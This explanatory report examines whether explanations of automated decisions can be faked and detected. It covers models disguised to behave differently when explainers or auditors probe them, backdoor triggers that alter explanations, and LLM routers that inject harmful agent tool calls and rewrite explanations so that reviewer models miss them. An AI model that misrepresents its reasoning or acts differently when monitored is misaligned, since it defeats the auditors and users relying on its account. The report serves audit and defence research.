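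The attack worked well on a transformer, a newer type of network. With DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, the faintest alteration changed the explanation by 26%, compared with 11% for noise. A stronger one changed it by 129%, compared with 69% for noise, while the network's confidence in its answer moved by about 3 percentage points. On ResNet-18, an older network, the faintest alteration changed the explanation by only 12%, compared with 15% for noise, so a subtle attacker gained nothing from the method. The noise result is also a concern, because it means the explanation changes noticeably even when nobody is attacking it.

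### Changing the training data or the reported scores

Attackers can also falsify explanations by planting examples in the training data. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists several such attacks. The trained model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The trigger may change only the explanation, or it may change both the explanation and the prediction, so that the explanation draws attention away from the prediction's real cause.

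In what the survey calls a "full disguise", the trigger changes the prediction but the explanation still looks normal. This limits how useful explanations are for detecting tampered models. The lender's secret promotional code was visible in the gradient, but an attacker who expected the gradients to be inspected would try to avoid leaving such an obvious sign.

An attacker might control only the scores that reach the auditor, for example as a broker or the operator of a logging system. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, assume that this attacker knows each individual's score and protected group but cannot see inside the model. The attack sorts people by score and repeatedly swaps the identities of people ranked close together. The list still contains the same scores, but some now belong to different people.

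Khan and Khan tried this on a model that predicted diabetes from a dataset of 520 patients. SHAP's attribution for gender fell to practically zero. With one setting, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell from 47 percentage points to 4. But the same setting worsened another fairness measure, which compares the groups' error rates, from 0.03 to −0.23, where zero is ideal. On the German credit data, the gap in positive predictions was already small, and five of the six reported settings widened it. An auditor who looked at several measures might therefore notice something odd. An auditor who could run the model directly would get the original scores, because the attack does not change the model.

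### Opposed interests and ambiguous explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that these attacks result from a more basic problem. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank refusing a loan. Because the refused applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, the bank has no incentive to reveal how its system works and good reason to give an explanation that nobody can contest.

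Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its decision. We therefore can't expect a bank to give the true reason, as we expect a witness in court to tell the truth despite having interests of their own. How much each feature contributed depends on the method, its settings, the background data and the exact shape of the model, and the bank chooses all of these. Even if the applicant suspects that the bank chose them selectively, there is no correct explanation to compare with the bank's.

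Regulators could limit this freedom by prescribing a method and a background group. But the bank would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues' diabetes example shows that this choice alone can change the explanation. They also see little use in having an examiner check the explanations. The examiner would need to run the model to find out whether an explanation fits it, and an examiner who can run the model would do better to test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner chooses.

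The argument from ambiguity applies well to a provider that picks whichever true explanation suits it, but less well to one that invents explanations. Slack and colleagues' reoffending model used only race to make predictions about real defendants, so an explanation that left out race was wrong under any definition of contribution. Similarly, the claim that the lender's applicant would have passed with an income of 1.2 is either true or false. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner can check this kind of consistency.

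Their advice to ignore the explanations also assumes that the examiner has access to the model. An applicant who has only the bank's letter cannot test the model. A true statement about what would have secured the loan is still useful to the applicant, even if the bank chose that statement for selfish reasons, but it is not evidence that the bank treated them fairly.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model judges people from different groups by the same criteria, even if nobody has manipulated the explanations. Certifying this requires knowing how the model would judge someone if their group changed and everything relevant stayed the same. Observed cases cannot show this without assumptions about causes, such as whether belonging to a group affects income. If they are right, even an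 honest provider would need more than an explanation to prove that its model is fair.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence against Slack and colleagues' attack is to query the model only on cases that could really occur. Baniecki and Biecek list this focused sampling as a defence in their survey. For the lender, it would mean changing monthly and yearly income together, so that a disguised model would find it much harder to tell the explainer's queries apart from real applications. This requires a good description of what real cases look like, which is hard to get when there are many features. It can also change what the explanation means, as when one version of SHAP assigned importance to the applicant's district, which the lender's formula ignores. Realistic sampling also does not stop a provider from choosing a flattering surrogate or a convenient counterfactual.

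Another idea is to combine methods, since a disguise designed for one may not work on the other. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reproduced the attack on the Florida records, then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They report that the product resisted the disguise better than either method alone. However, they tested only disguises designed for LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledge that a fair comparison would need one designed for the combination. Multiplying two negative values also loses their sign. For the lender's applicant, the products are 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 for income and −0.9 × −0.72 = 0.65 for debt, so the result no longer shows that the debt counted against them.

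Smoothing is a defence against altered inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the network's sharp corners with gentle curves when calculating the explanation, but left the network used for prediction unchanged. This lowers the curvature λ, and therefore the limit on how far the gradient can turn. Smoothing largely restored the original explanation maps for manipulated images. In tests where the attacker knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed explanations directly, they were still much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones, though not immune.

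This test is more demanding than any applied to Chauhan and colleagues' combination. However, a smoothed explanation describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Smoothing also offers little protection against a dishonest provider, which could change the network itself.

The newest of these defences avoids artificial inputs entirely. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, work from decisions that a model has already made about real cases. They fit a function to each feature so that, for any set J of known features,

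C(x) ≈ F( Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G )

where C(x) is the model's decision, the sum runs over the features in J, and G is the starting estimate when no features are known. F converts the total into a probability if the decision is a yes or no. The value fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much learning feature j should change one's prediction of the decision. Since nobody sends the model any invented cases, a disguised model never has a reason to switch to its harmless behaviour.

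Rawal and colleagues tested this on credit and reoffending models disguised using Slack and colleagues' method. In each of ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first for more than 89% of cases, and in six it did so for every case. LIME and SHAP ranked it first for no more than 5% of cases in all but one comparison, where a decoy still ranked first more often than the hidden feature.

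These are impressive results against that attack, but Rule of Thumb, unlike LIME and SHAP, measures how well a feature predicts the decision, whether or not the model uses it. It could therefore also assign importance to the applicant's district. Rawal and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets them look for links between the decisions and race or gender even when the model never receives that information. Such a link could give an auditor reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the model relies on the feature.

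A provider could also design a model for which Rule of Thumb would give a misleading explanation. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and half of each sex own their homes. The lender approves only women who own their homes and men who do not. Sex affects every decision, but if you know only an applicant's sex, or only whether they own a home, their chance of approval is still one half. Rule of Thumb adds up separate contributions from each feature, so it would give both features zero. Shapley values would give each feature 0.25 for an approved applicant. Rule of Thumb defends against one kind of disguise but would miss this one, which SHAP would expose.

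Finally, the method depends on honest records. Rawal and colleagues also used it to examine how Amazon ranks products, and found that products sold by Amazon itself had an advantage, which explanations based on an imitation of the ranking system had missed. They scraped the listings from Amazon's website, so Amazon had no say in which ones they used. A lender's decisions are not public, so an auditor would probably have to ask the lender for them, and the lender could again choose which ones to provide.

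## Can the recipient detect a false explanation?

A person with only one decision and one explanation cannot show that the explanation hides the real reason if the provider has taken basic care. People who pool their decisions and explanations can catch a provider in a contradiction, but they may need thousands of comparable cases. A regulator that can send the model any input has a much better chance of detecting a false explanation, but it can usually learn more from the decisions than from the explanations.

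### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a dishonest provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He cannot admit this, so he gives each person a different reason that happens to fit them. A provider can likewise decide with one classifier, C, and explain the decision as if it came from another, C′, which it makes up for that case.

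Divide each input x into legitimate features x_l, which the provider is happy to mention, and hidden features x_d. The made-up classifier has to meet two conditions:

coherence: C′(x) = C(x) for this person's input x

legitimacy: C′(x_l, x_d) = C′(x_l, x_d′) for all values of x_l, x_d and x_d′

Coherence means that C′ gives this person the same verdict as the real classifier. Legitimacy means that changing the hidden features never changes the verdict C′ gives, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of C′ will omit those features.

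Suppose a lender secretly subtracts 0.5 from the score of anyone from a certain district. An applicant from there has an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.5, so their score is 0.60 − 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.35, and the lender refuses them. The lender then invents an explanation that leaves out the district, using the formula 0.4 × income − 0.9 × debt, which gives −0.05 and so also leads to a refusal. The lender reports only the refusal and the contributions from the invented formula, +0.40 for income and −0.45 for debt. If the applicant checks that these contributions use the right figures and lead to a refusal, they will find nothing wrong.

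A provider can easily find a legitimate classifier that gives a particular person the verdict it needs. Reversing every verdict of a legitimate classifier produces another legitimate classifier, so exactly half of them give that person the needed verdict. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a simple method for decision trees that removes every question about a hidden feature and keeps the branch that the person would have followed.

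### Looking for conflicting answers

The lender is more likely to be caught if the applicant meets someone from another district who also has an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.5. That person's score is 0.15, so the lender approves them. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases with identical legitimate features but different verdicts an *incoherent pair*.

Any provider with something to hide must have at least one incoherent pair among its possible inputs. If there were none, changing the hidden features would never change a verdict, so the real classifier would be legitimate and the provider would not need a false explanation.

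When two people share the stated reason but get different decisions, how much that proves depends on what the explanation implies. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that a stated reason always leads to the stated decision. Under that assumption, a bouncer who blames white shoes for a refusal is exposed if he admits somebody else in white shoes. But a notice that gives debt as the "main reason" for a refusal does not imply that everyone with that much debt will be refused, so an approved applicant with the same debt does not contradict it.

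To see how common incoherent pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the 24 features of the German credit data. They treated four of the features as ones a lender would want to hide. For each of 50 people, they then substituted the other 49 people's values for those four features, one person at a time, and kept everything else the same. The table shows how often the verdict changed, and how many independent pairs one would need at that rate for a 95% chance of finding a conflict.

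| Hidden feature changed | Verdicts that changed | Pairs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | about 160 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | about 1,110 |
| Age | 1.40% | about 210 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | about 130 |
| All four | 4.25% | about 70 |

The paper reports between 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%. When the researchers filled in one hidden feature at random instead of copying it from a real person, 8.09% of the verdicts changed. However, a provider might recognise such profiles as artificial.

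Rarer conflicts, such as those involving the lender's secret promotional code, take many more pairs to find. If one pair in 1,000 is incoherent, 100 independent pairs have only a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% chance of including an incoherent one. A 95% chance requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 pairs.

A provider can slow the search further by limiting how many queries each user can make, or by banning users who make too many.

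Severe discrimination is easier to find. If nobody gains from belonging to the disfavoured group, the share of incoherent pairs equals the difference between the approval rates that the same people would have as members of each group. For example, if 50% would be approved as members of the favoured group and 40% as members of the other, 10% of pairs are incoherent, and 29 pairs are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. Thousands of pairs are needed when discrimination changes few decisions, but even one decision in 1,000 affects 1,000 people if a lender has a million applicants.

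All these figures assume that someone can submit two applications that differ only in the hidden features. A group of real customers would need two members who happen to match on everything else, which is plausible with two legitimate features but very unlikely with twenty.

### Local explanations and small regions

Another approach is to check an explanation against people who are similar but not identical. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a local explanation as a pair (R, g), where R is a region around the person's case and g is a simple rule that should imitate the model inside R. For example, the lender might say that among applicants whose income and debt are within 0.1 of yours, it refuses anyone with a debt above 0.75. LIME and gradients also give explanations of this kind, but usually without stating the region.

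The local error of an explanation is the share of cases in R for which g and the model give different outputs. An auditor receives n randomly drawn cases with their decisions and explanations, and wants to estimate how many of the explanations have a local error above some tolerance γ. Only cases inside an explanation's R can be used to estimate its local error. If R covers one applicant in 10,000, the auditor needs about 100,000 applicants to expect ten inside it.

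Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this is unavoidable in general. Write λ for the share of the population in the smallest region. They describe an auditing procedure that succeeds, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, with

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ and ε₂ set the precision. They also show that no procedure can do much better in the worst case, because n has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. One might hope to combine weak evidence from many thinly populated regions. To rule this out, they construct models for which a handful of cases from a region carries no information at all about whether its explanation is accurate.

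Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, designed to be difficult, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 features and one in 94 billion with 24. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, a method that looks for large regions, can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. Their results do not cover SHAP, because it is unclear which region a Shapley value describes. This hardly makes SHAP easier to check, since the recipient has no claim about neighbouring cases to compare with the model's decisions.

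Passing such an audit would still prove little, because an explanation whose region contains only the applicant has a local error of zero but gives no information beyond the decision.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their proof supports this for anyone who has to wait for random cases, but someone who can choose the queries could make 100 of them inside one region and estimate its local error to within about 10 percentage points. This would require knowing what realistic cases in that region look like, but the size of the region would no longer matter.

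### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Pooling explanations helps even less when all of them are true. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if the provider's own procedure produced another that ranks higher by the provider's stated criterion. For example, a lender might say it prefers counterfactuals that change as few features as possible. It is cherry-picking if it tells a woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work when its procedure also found that being a man would have been enough.

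In one simulation, a provider explained income predictions from US census data and avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had all the code. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor could tell that it had not. When the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, only 8 of the first 100 cases showed that the claim was false, and none of those were among the first 10. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10 random cases would miss the false claim about 43% of the time. A provider could also look at the possible counterfactuals first and then announce whichever criterion favours the one it prefers.

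Selection is harder for an auditor to detect without the random seeds that the provider used. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 matched pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by the stated criterion. Recipients who have only their explanations usually cannot detect the selection at all.

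Recipients may be able to detect a false explanation if the provider has committed itself to a simple kind of model. For example, if the provider claims to use a linear model, but the pooled explanations show that a higher income helps women and hurts men, the claim must be false. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the criterion and the seeds in advance, which seems more promising than trying to detect the selection afterwards.

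### Surrogates that err in one group's favour

A group has a better chance of detecting a fairwashed surrogate, because it can run the published rules on its members' cases. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) look at which people the surrogate and the model decide differently. In the earlier example, the surrogate agreed with its model on 96.5% of decisions, but it approved 35 of the 265 women the model had refused (13%) and none of the refused men.

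The detector FRAUD-Detect calculates the surrogate's error rates for each group, treating the model's decisions as the right answers. It summarises the difference between the groups with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold. In tests on three datasets with four types of model, the divergence rose as the surrogate was made to look fairer. In one case on the Florida reoffending records, halving the surrogate's racial gap quadrupled the divergence.

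The threshold cannot be zero, because an honest surrogate can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose it approves 90% of the people whom the model approved and 10% of those whom the model refused, in both groups alike. A 13-point gap in the model then becomes

13 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 10.4 points

in the surrogate, although nobody intended this. If the threshold is too high, however, a provider that knows about the detector can stay below it. On the Florida records, one model had a gap of 21.4 points. With the threshold at 0.2, Shamsabadi and colleagues found an accurate surrogate that showed no gap and raised no alarm. At 0.1, the fairest one that escaped detection had a gap of 10.7 points. They describe the detector as robust, but this provider could still hide half of its model's unfairness.

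FRAUD-Detect needs each person's group and the model's decision about them. Anyone with that information can also calculate the model's own gap without a surrogate. The detector adds evidence that the provider doctored its explanation, which could matter if the provider claims that the surrogate describes its model.

### A regulator with unlimited queries

Applicants have no way to catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises LIME's or SHAP's artificial inputs, because they never see its answers to those inputs. A regulator does. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, have the auditor collect real cases independently and ask the model about both these and the explainer's invented variations. Each answer gets the score

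a / (a + b)

where a is the distance to nearby real cases with the opposite verdict and b is the distance to those with the same verdict. Suppose the model approves an invented applicant who is at distance 1 from refused applicants and 3 from approved ones. The score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which is suspiciously low. If low scores are much more common among invented cases than among real ones, the model is probably treating the two differently.

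Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the German credit data, the Florida records and data about crime in US communities, using Slack and colleagues' disguise. Their detector compares the two sets of scores and outputs a single number. For SHAP, the detector caught every disguised model with no false alarms at any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12. For LIME, it did so only at thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12. That range is no wider than the variation between repeated trials, so a regulator who had to set the threshold in advance could easily get it wrong.

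The auditor can also replace suspicious variations with new ones before calculating the explanation. This usually restored the hidden feature to the top of the list. But realistic reference cases can be expensive to collect, and thousands of queries may alert the provider. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a provider that uses the disguise only occasionally.

A recipient could instead try to screen for manipulated explanations with a general quality score. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) sensibly requires such scores to rate explanations from a disguised model lower, on average, than honest ones. Scores that work by altering the input are vulnerable because the disguised model may recognise those altered inputs too.

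A regulator can avoid many of these difficulties by ignoring the explanations and testing pairs of applicants who differ only in sex or district. Even 3,000 pairs would be easy to test. If none of them conflicts, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 pairs like those tested would. Ruling out conflicts altogether would require testing every possible input, which is feasible for a few yes-or-no features but not for images. Honest explanations could shorten the search. *XAudit* (2022) reports that they significantly reduced the average number of queries in its experiments, although the worst-case results were pessimistic. However, it leaves incorrect explanations, which a suspicious regulator has to worry about, to future work.

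Unlimited queries are also of little use if the provider gives the regulator different answers from those it gives customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests for inconsistencies between sources. In its simulations on census data, providers altered their answers just enough to raise the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions to 80% of the other group's. The test caught 80% of providers that changed answers at random, 70% of those that used positive discrimination and 57% of those that shifted scores. Customers could supply one such source by pooling their decision letters, even if they cannot check the explanations in the letters. Yadav and colleagues consider consistency checks plausible but hard, and propose instead that the provider prove cryptographically that it used the same model for everyone.

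## What protects an output and its explanation on the way to the reader?

An encrypted connection protects a message only until the next computer decrypts it, and that computer often belongs to an intermediary. The recipient can detect changes made by the intermediary only if the provider has digitally signed both the output and the explanation. Some small providers of language models sign whole responses, but the major ones do not appear to. Even a valid signature does not show that the explanation was true when the provider signed it.

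### Two connections instead of one

Suppose the refused applicant had applied through a broker's website. The browser's connection to the broker and the broker's connection to the lender are both encrypted with TLS, the standard protocol, which stops outsiders from reading or changing messages on either connection. But the broker decrypts the lender's letter and encrypts it again for the applicant. Before re-encrypting it, the broker could replace "debt" with "income" as the main reason for the refusal. Both connections would still be secure, and the browser would show no warning.

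Many users of language models are in the same position because they reach the models through a router, a service that connects to many providers, chooses a model for each request and passes back the answer. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 10 million users for OpenRouter, one of the largest routers. A router ends the user's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider, so it can read the full request and response (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). A request can also pass through several routers in a row. Users typically choose only the first and cannot see the others, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

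An ordinary eavesdropper would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that a router doesn't have to do either, because the user has authorised it to read the messages. The user never agreed to let it change them, but TLS does not distinguish permission to read messages from permission to change them.

### Nine routers out of 428

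In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. In another 17 cases, routers stole and used cloud-computing credentials that the researchers had planted as bait.

The nine routers are about 2% of the 428 tested, but the share of responses affected may be different. The sample came from cheap and informal sources, so it is weak evidence about the large commercial services. Even for the routers sampled, 2% may be too low. Help Net Security reports that one router changed nothing until it had handled 50 requests, and another targeted sessions in which commands ran without the user's approval. A short test could easily miss both. The count also covers only malicious code, so it would exclude a router that only reworded explanations.

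Choosing an honest operator reduces the risk but does not remove it. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into the router software LiteLLM, which gave them access to every request and response on the affected systems.

### An explanation rewritten to fit

Altered responses matter most for agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as editing files or running commands. A response to an agent contains text for the user and tool calls, which are structured instructions for the software to carry out. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, studied what happens when a router changes the tool calls. They ran four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) on three real programming tasks, trying 400 harmful actions on each task, or 1,200 runs per setup. They replayed recorded responses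 from the provider, so any difference in what an agent did came from the router.

Without extra defences, the agents blocked none of the harmful actions. More restrictive settings made no difference, even a planning mode in Claude Code that is supposed to be read-only. That mode works by instructing the model not to change anything, so it could not stop a change the router made after the model had finished.

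In one version of the experiment, the router also rewrote the explanation so that the harmful action looked like a natural response to the user's request. A developer who compared the action with the explanation would have found that they matched. A match does not show where either came from, because whoever changes the action can change the explanation too. Likewise, a broker who changes the lender's score can change the attributions to match.

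Fu and colleagues then gave Claude Code two extra defences: a list of approved websites and software packages, and a second language model that reviewed each action before it ran. The second model used a connection that bypassed the router. The table shows the results for the version with rewritten explanations.

| Defence | Harmful actions blocked | Share of blocked actions that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
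| Approved list | 31.1% | 43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 24.0% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 42.8% | 53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.8% | 20.4% |

Even the best reviewer missed nearly half the harmful actions. Luo and colleagues got similar results with other detectors, the best of which caught 30% of the altered actions on a set of coding problems. All these defences judge whether an action looks harmful, but they cannot tell whether the model produced it. A well-chosen replacement looks normal, just as "income" is an ordinary reason for refusing a loan.

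### How a digital signature works

The recipient needs something that the provider can produce and the intermediary cannot. A digital signature has three steps, which Yao and colleagues write roughly as follows:

d = H(m)

σ = Sign(secret key, d)

Verify(public key, d, σ) = accept or reject

Here m is the message and H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. The provider keeps the secret key to itself, publishes the public key, and sends the signature σ with the message.

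We can do this by hand with a small version of the RSA signature scheme. Suppose the lender signs only the main reason for the refusal, "debt". To compute the hash, the lender adds up the letters' positions in the alphabet and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. This gives 4 + 5 + 2 + 20 = 31. The lender then uses its secret key, 7, by raising 31 to the seventh power and again taking the remainder after dividing by 33. The result, 4, is the signature.

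The public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. The applicant raises the signature to the third power, which gives 64, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The hash of the word "debt" is also 31, so the applicant accepts it.

If the broker changes "debt" to "income", the letters add up to 59 and the hash becomes 26. The signature still gives 31, so the applicant rejects the message. To get the altered message accepted, the broker would have to find a signature that gives 26. With such small numbers, it could try every possible signature, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

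The hash function has to be strong too. The letters of "cash" also add up to 31, so the broker could replace "debt" with "cash" and the old signature would remain valid. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash.

In a real letter, the signature must cover much more than one word. The next table lists what the lender should include and what the broker could do if each item were missing.

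| Signed item | What the broker could do without it |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Present a cheap model's answer as an expensive one's |
| Input (income 0.5, debt 0.8) | Submit different figures and pass on the result |
| Output (−0.42, refused) | Change the decision |
| Explanation (income +0.30, debt −0.72) | Change the reasons |
| Time | Pass off an old letter as a new one |

The lender should include the input in what it signs, because the broker could change it before submitting it. If the broker changed the applicant's debt from 0.8 to 1.8, the lender would correctly calculate a score of −1.32 from the altered input and sign it. The applicant would discover the change only by comparing the signed input with the figures they had entered. The lender should also put everything under one signature. If it signed the decision and the explanation separately, the broker could attach one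 applicant's explanation to another's refusal, and both signatures would be valid.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes adding a signature over the request and the whole response to existing language-model services. These services often send a response in many small pieces, so Guan links the pieces in a chain. In simplified form,

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(piece i))

where the starting value c₀ comes from the request. The provider signs the final value, which changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders a piece. If the response is cut short, the signed final value never arrives.

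### Replayed and missing signatures

An intermediary can sometimes mislead a recipient without changing anything the provider signed. Suppose the applicant pays off the debt and applies again through the broker, which sends back the old refusal with its genuine signature. The time in the letter might reveal this, but it is more reliable for the applicant's software to send a new random number, called a nonce, with each request and require the lender to include it in the signed message. Guan uses a nonce. Luo and colleagues instead sign the session number and the turn number in the conversation.

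The broker could also delete the signature. Software that treats signatures as optional would then accept the letter as an ordinary unsigned one. Guan's design lets the user require a signature, and a service that cannot provide one should then return an error. But this request also passes through the broker, so the user's software must still reject unsigned answers.

To detect a forged or missing signature, the user's software must know in advance that the provider signs its responses, and it must have the right public key. If the key came through the broker, the broker could supply its own key and sign whatever it liked. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching the key directly from the provider's website or including it when the user installs the software. An intermediary can still refuse to deliver a response, but the user will notice.

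### Signing the action but not the explanation

Luo and colleagues built a working system of this kind, called sign-c. A gateway next to the model signs each response, and a small program on the user's computer checks it before the agent acts. The signed record is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s and t identify the session and the turn, q is the request and c contains the tool calls and the reason the model stopped writing. The function κ puts these into a standard form, so that harmless changes such as different spacing do not affect the hash.

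In tests on a widely used router, sign-c rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 genuine ones. It typically added 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the model's response time, and part of that delay came from an optional layer of encryption. The tests of harmless reformatting covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not responses that a router had reassembled from pieces or converted between providers' formats.

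The signature does not cover the explanatory text. If the lender used this system, the broker could not change the refusal but could still replace "debt" with "income". Luo and colleagues left the text out because routers often reformat it, and signing it would make the software reject honest responses. That choice makes sense for their priority, which was to stop agents from carrying out forged actions, but it does not help someone deciding whether to trust an explanation. The optional encryption should reveal changes to the text, since it detects tampering with anything it encrypts, but Luo and colleagues present it as a way to keep messages private and list unprotected prose among the system's limitations.

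When nobody needs to reformat the text, as with a lender's letter, the sender can sign all of it. For services that need to change a response on the way, Guan proposes that each trusted intermediary sign a record linking the version it received to the one it passed on. The recipient can then see who made a change, but the record does not prove that the change was reasonable.

### Who signs responses today

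As of November 2026, no major provider of language models appears to sign whole responses. Liu and colleagues reported in April that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the user and the model. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, August 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, states that recipients still had to rely on the provider's own account of what produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) states that users cannot check whether a response came from the claimed model or whether an attacker has tampered with it.

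Computing requirements are unlikely to be the obstacle, given Luo and colleagues' results. The blogger meawoppl (2026) argues that every major company could start signing immediately, since they already authenticate each request. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a way to prove that OpenAI had returned a particular output.

Some smaller providers already sign their responses. Phala issues signed receipts that contain hashes of the exact request and response. EigenLabs signs the model identifier, prompt and output of every response, according to its *Verify Signature*. Either signature would cover an explanation included in the response.

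EigenLabs' format joins the signed items without separators, so the signed text doesn't show where the prompt ends and the answer begins. For example, the prompt "Give one reason: debt" followed by the answer " is too high" produces the same text as the prompt "Give one reason:" followed by the answer " debt is too high". Anyone who didn't write the prompt could be misled into thinking that the model came up with debt by itself.

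### The signatures on Claude's reasoning

Anthropic does attach a "signature" to one part of its responses, the "thinking block", which contains the reasoning that its Claude models often write out before answering. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the signature field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends the block back with the next message, and Anthropic decrypts the copy so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

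Only Anthropic can check this field. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes tests suggesting that the field contains authenticated encryption rather than a digital signature. Authenticated encryption also reveals tampering, but checking it requires the secret key, and there is no public key that readers could use instead.

The same tests showed that Anthropic accepted an unmodified block in a different conversation and even from a different account. For newer models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks whether a block comes back with the same earlier messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that produced it. If anything has changed, the service returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the block dropped. The check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos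 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Blocks from some models also work only in the account that created them or one linked to it.

Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation, in this case customers training other models on its models' outputs, especially their reasoning, without permission. It was not meant to protect readers from intermediaries. The check covers only what came before the block, so it should not raise an error if an intermediary rewrites the answer that follows.

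Readers never see the full reasoning. They get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, nothing. They cannot decrypt the encrypted block containing the original reasoning, so they cannot compare the summary with it, and an intermediary could rewrite the summary while leaving the block intact. Sending the block back would not expose the change, because Anthropic reconstructs the reasoning from the block. Even with the original, readers would not know whether it was faithful, because written reasoning often omits things that changed the answer.

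### When the provider signs something false

The lender that secretly penalised one district could sign its invented explanation, and the applicant's software would correctly confirm that the letter came from the lender and was unchanged. The lender could also sign a statement that it used its declared model while running a different one. Guan acknowledges that a valid signature from a dishonest signer proves only that the signer issued the statement. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that providers are honest.

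Signed letters would still make it easier to prove that an explanation was false once someone found a contradiction. The refused applicant would first have to find the person from another district who had the same income and debt but got the loan. Their two signed letters would then show that the lender had issued both decisions, so the lender could not blame the broker or accuse them of forgery.

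## Can cryptography prove that the declared model produced the output and the explanation?

Cryptography lets a provider publish a value that commits it to one secret model, then prove to each recipient that this model produced the output and that the explanation came from running a declared procedure on that model. For a small neural network, the proof takes about a minute. For large language models, the fastest provers of 2026 take roughly 40 to 95 times as long as running the model. These proofs do not establish that the model is accurate or that the explanation procedure describes it well.

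### Committing to a secret model

The lender could settle any doubt about its formula by publishing the weights, 0.6 and −0.9, but it wants to keep them from competitors. It can instead publish a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights and some random numbers. A commitment must be *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out the weights from it, and *binding*, meaning the lender cannot later pretend it committed to different weights.

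We can make one by hand, using only remainders after division by 23. The lender writes its weights in tenths, as 6 and −9, picks a random number r for each, and calculates

commitment = 2^weight × 3^r

In this arithmetic, powers of 2 and 3 repeat every 11 steps, so a weight of −9 counts as 2. If the random numbers are 4 for income and 2 for debt, the commitments are 9 and 13.

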